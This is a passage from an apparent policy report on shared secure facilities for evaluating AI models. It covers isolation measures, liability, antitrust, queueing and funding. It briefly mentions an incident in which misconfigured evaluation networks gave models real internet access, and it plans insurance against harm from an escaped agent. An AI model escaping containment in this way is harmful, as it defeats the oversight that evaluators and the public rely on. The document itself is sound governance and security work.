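With no walls, *q* is 1 and the average is 0.2. If the walls stop the intruder four times out of five, *q* is 0.2 and the average falls to about 0.06. The walls therefore help more than halving the break-in risk again, which would only lower the average to 0.1.

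The Irregular failures are the best evidence that a shared environment can fail for everyone at once, although they weren't thefts. One evaluator's mistaken network settings gave four developers' models access to the real internet. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which systems that appear independent fail together because they rely on the same part.

Evaluators at separate sites may be less independent than they think if they use the same tools, because their sites can still fail together. If all ten evaluators ran their tests on Hawk, a serious flaw in it could expose them all. Suppose that half of each site's 5% annual risk came from shared software. The ten sites would then have a 2.5% chance of failing together each year, which is higher than the shared site's 2%.

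A facility can make its walls stronger in several ways:

- Each member has its own storage, network and encryption keys. No administrator can open a member's files without a second person's approval.
- The manager installs each update in an empty compartment first, tests it, and then moves members over in small groups.
- Outside attackers start with one member's account every year and try to reach another member's files.
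- If the manager finds a fault in any shared system, every member hears about it within a day, even if only one appears to be affected.

Members also need another place to run evaluations if the facility closes after a breach. An agreement with a second host, tested once a year, would let the most urgent evaluations continue.

### What members still have to do themselves

A facility can log what people do at its terminals, but it can't stop them from discussing what they saw there later, at a conference for example. Each evaluator still has to choose its staff carefully, train them and separate those who work for rival developers. The research data centres hold individuals responsible for breaches, and an AI facility could do the same by asking every user to sign a personal undertaking. It could suspend a user who breaks the rules without suspending the whole firm, unless the firm encouraged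 or ignored the behaviour.

Draft reports are another security gap, because they can reveal an unfixed flaw as clearly as the original transcript. The raw evidence may stay inside the facility, but once a checker has approved an export, the evaluator's staff write about it on their own laptops, email drafts to colleagues and negotiate redactions with the developer. Members could instead write sensitive sections inside the facility and take them out only after the redactions are final.

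The facility's staff also shouldn't judge whether a finding is right. A checker could delay an awkward conclusion by repeatedly asking for changes. The rules should limit checkers to looking for specified kinds of secret, require them to explain refusals in writing, and set them a deadline, perhaps two working days. A second checker could hear appeals.

A facility also can't supply expertise. One project that Adan and colleagues studied tested AI on fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries, using a single consumer-grade GPU. African hospitals supplied the scans but had no part in designing the test or analysing the results. The price of hardware was evidently not what kept them out of that work, so a shared computer room wouldn't have helped.

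### Liability and competition law

When secrets leak from a shared site, the host may blame a member's careless employee while the member blames the host's security. They can settle much of this beforehand by agreeing that whoever controlled the cause of a loss is liable for it. The host would be liable for failures in the building, the network and the separation between members, and each member for those of its own staff and code. If the logs don't show what happened, the host should bear the loss, because it keeps the logs.

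Neither side may be able to pay. If a breach cost developers $20 million and had a 2% chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be:

0.02 × $20 million = $400,000 a year

An insurer would charge more than this, so insurance alone could raise the facility's costs by over a third. A small consortium could buy less cover and cap its liability, leaving developers to bear part of the risk. Developers may accept that if they trust the shared site more than ten separate ones. The facility should also be a separate legal entity, so that a claim against it doesn't bankrupt its members. Its insurance should cover third parties harmed by an escaped agent.

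Competition law matters here because the members sell similar services. They can usually share a building, but they can't use meetings there to agree on prices or divide up clients. The 2023 consortium proposal would have set fixed prices for evaluations, which raises this problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledged that American antitrust law also applies to nonprofits and suggested that evaluators might receive an exemption.

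A facility doesn't need one if it publishes the prices of its own services and lets members set their fees privately. It should admit evaluators on published security criteria, because excluding a competitor without good reason risks a lawsuit. Only the manager should see the names in the booking calendar. If members can see that SecureBio has reserved three weeks in March for a certain developer, they learn about a competitor's business and perhaps the timing of an unreleased model.

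### Waiting for a slot

A site is cheapest per test when it is always full, but then nobody can get in. Suppose that the facility can host one white-box test at a time, each test takes three weeks, and requests arrive at random. If *ρ* is the share of the year in which the site is busy, the average wait is:

wait = 3 weeks × ρ ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ))

Ten tests a year would keep the site busy for 30 of 52 weeks, and the average wait would be about two weeks. With 15 tests, it would be busy for 45 weeks, and the average wait would rise to almost ten weeks. Requests don't arrive at random, though, because developers often release competing models within weeks of each other, so the queue would be longest when evaluators most need the site. Even a two-week wait would have made SecureBio miss its four-day test of Astra.

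The members should therefore plan for a site that is empty almost half the time. A second room and another pair of servers would add $330,000 a year in the earlier example, or $33,000 for each of ten members. Members could also reserve some weeks for tests of unreleased models and send less sensitive work to a commercial host. When two urgent requests clash, the rules should give priority to the model with the greater potential for harm, regardless of which member pays more.

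### Who pays and who votes

A donor-funded facility may close when its donors' priorities change. Adan and colleagues found that all twelve African evaluation projects they studied relied on temporary resources. One of them, IrokoBench, combined five short-term sources, each with its own application. A secured site must keep its guards and monitors in place between projects, so it needs funding commitments of several years, preferably from more than one source.

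Developers have far more money, but they have an interest in the results. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading companies pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. The paper estimates this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on top companies' individual spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Even the lower figure would pay for the illustrative facility eight times over.

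Under their plan, the fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no assessor would depend on the company it was testing. Assessors who worked with a single company would rotate after a set period. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust trouble when competitors pool their money. Koivula and Tlaie compare the arrangement to the German TÜV inspection bodies, which began after a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure their boilers.

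The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Factory owners paid for strict inspections partly because an exploding boiler would destroy their own property. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people, so developers have less reason to want a strict inspector. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators and business customers as other possible payers. They think even a small levy on the industry could fund many more audits, but they don't recommend any one funding model because there is little evidence on which works best.

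Voting rules can limit the influence of whoever pays. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, richer member states contribute more money, but each state has one vote. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that some large contributors have sought influence in proportion to their payments and mostly failed. A shared facility could give each evaluator one vote and funders none, and cap any one funder's share at, say, a quarter of the budget. With a budget of $1.2 million, losing the largest funder would leave a gap of at most $300,000, which a modest reserve could cover for a year.

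Members could still find it hard to criticise a host they depend on. Adan and colleagues found that African teams which designed their own evaluations but relied on others' infrastructure never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. The practical concern remains, because members may censor themselves if a provider can withdraw access at will. The facility's contracts should guarantee access for several years, allow removal only for a proven breach of published rules, and let members appeal to someone outside the facility. Members should also be able to move their tasks, code and sealed records to another host in a format it can use.
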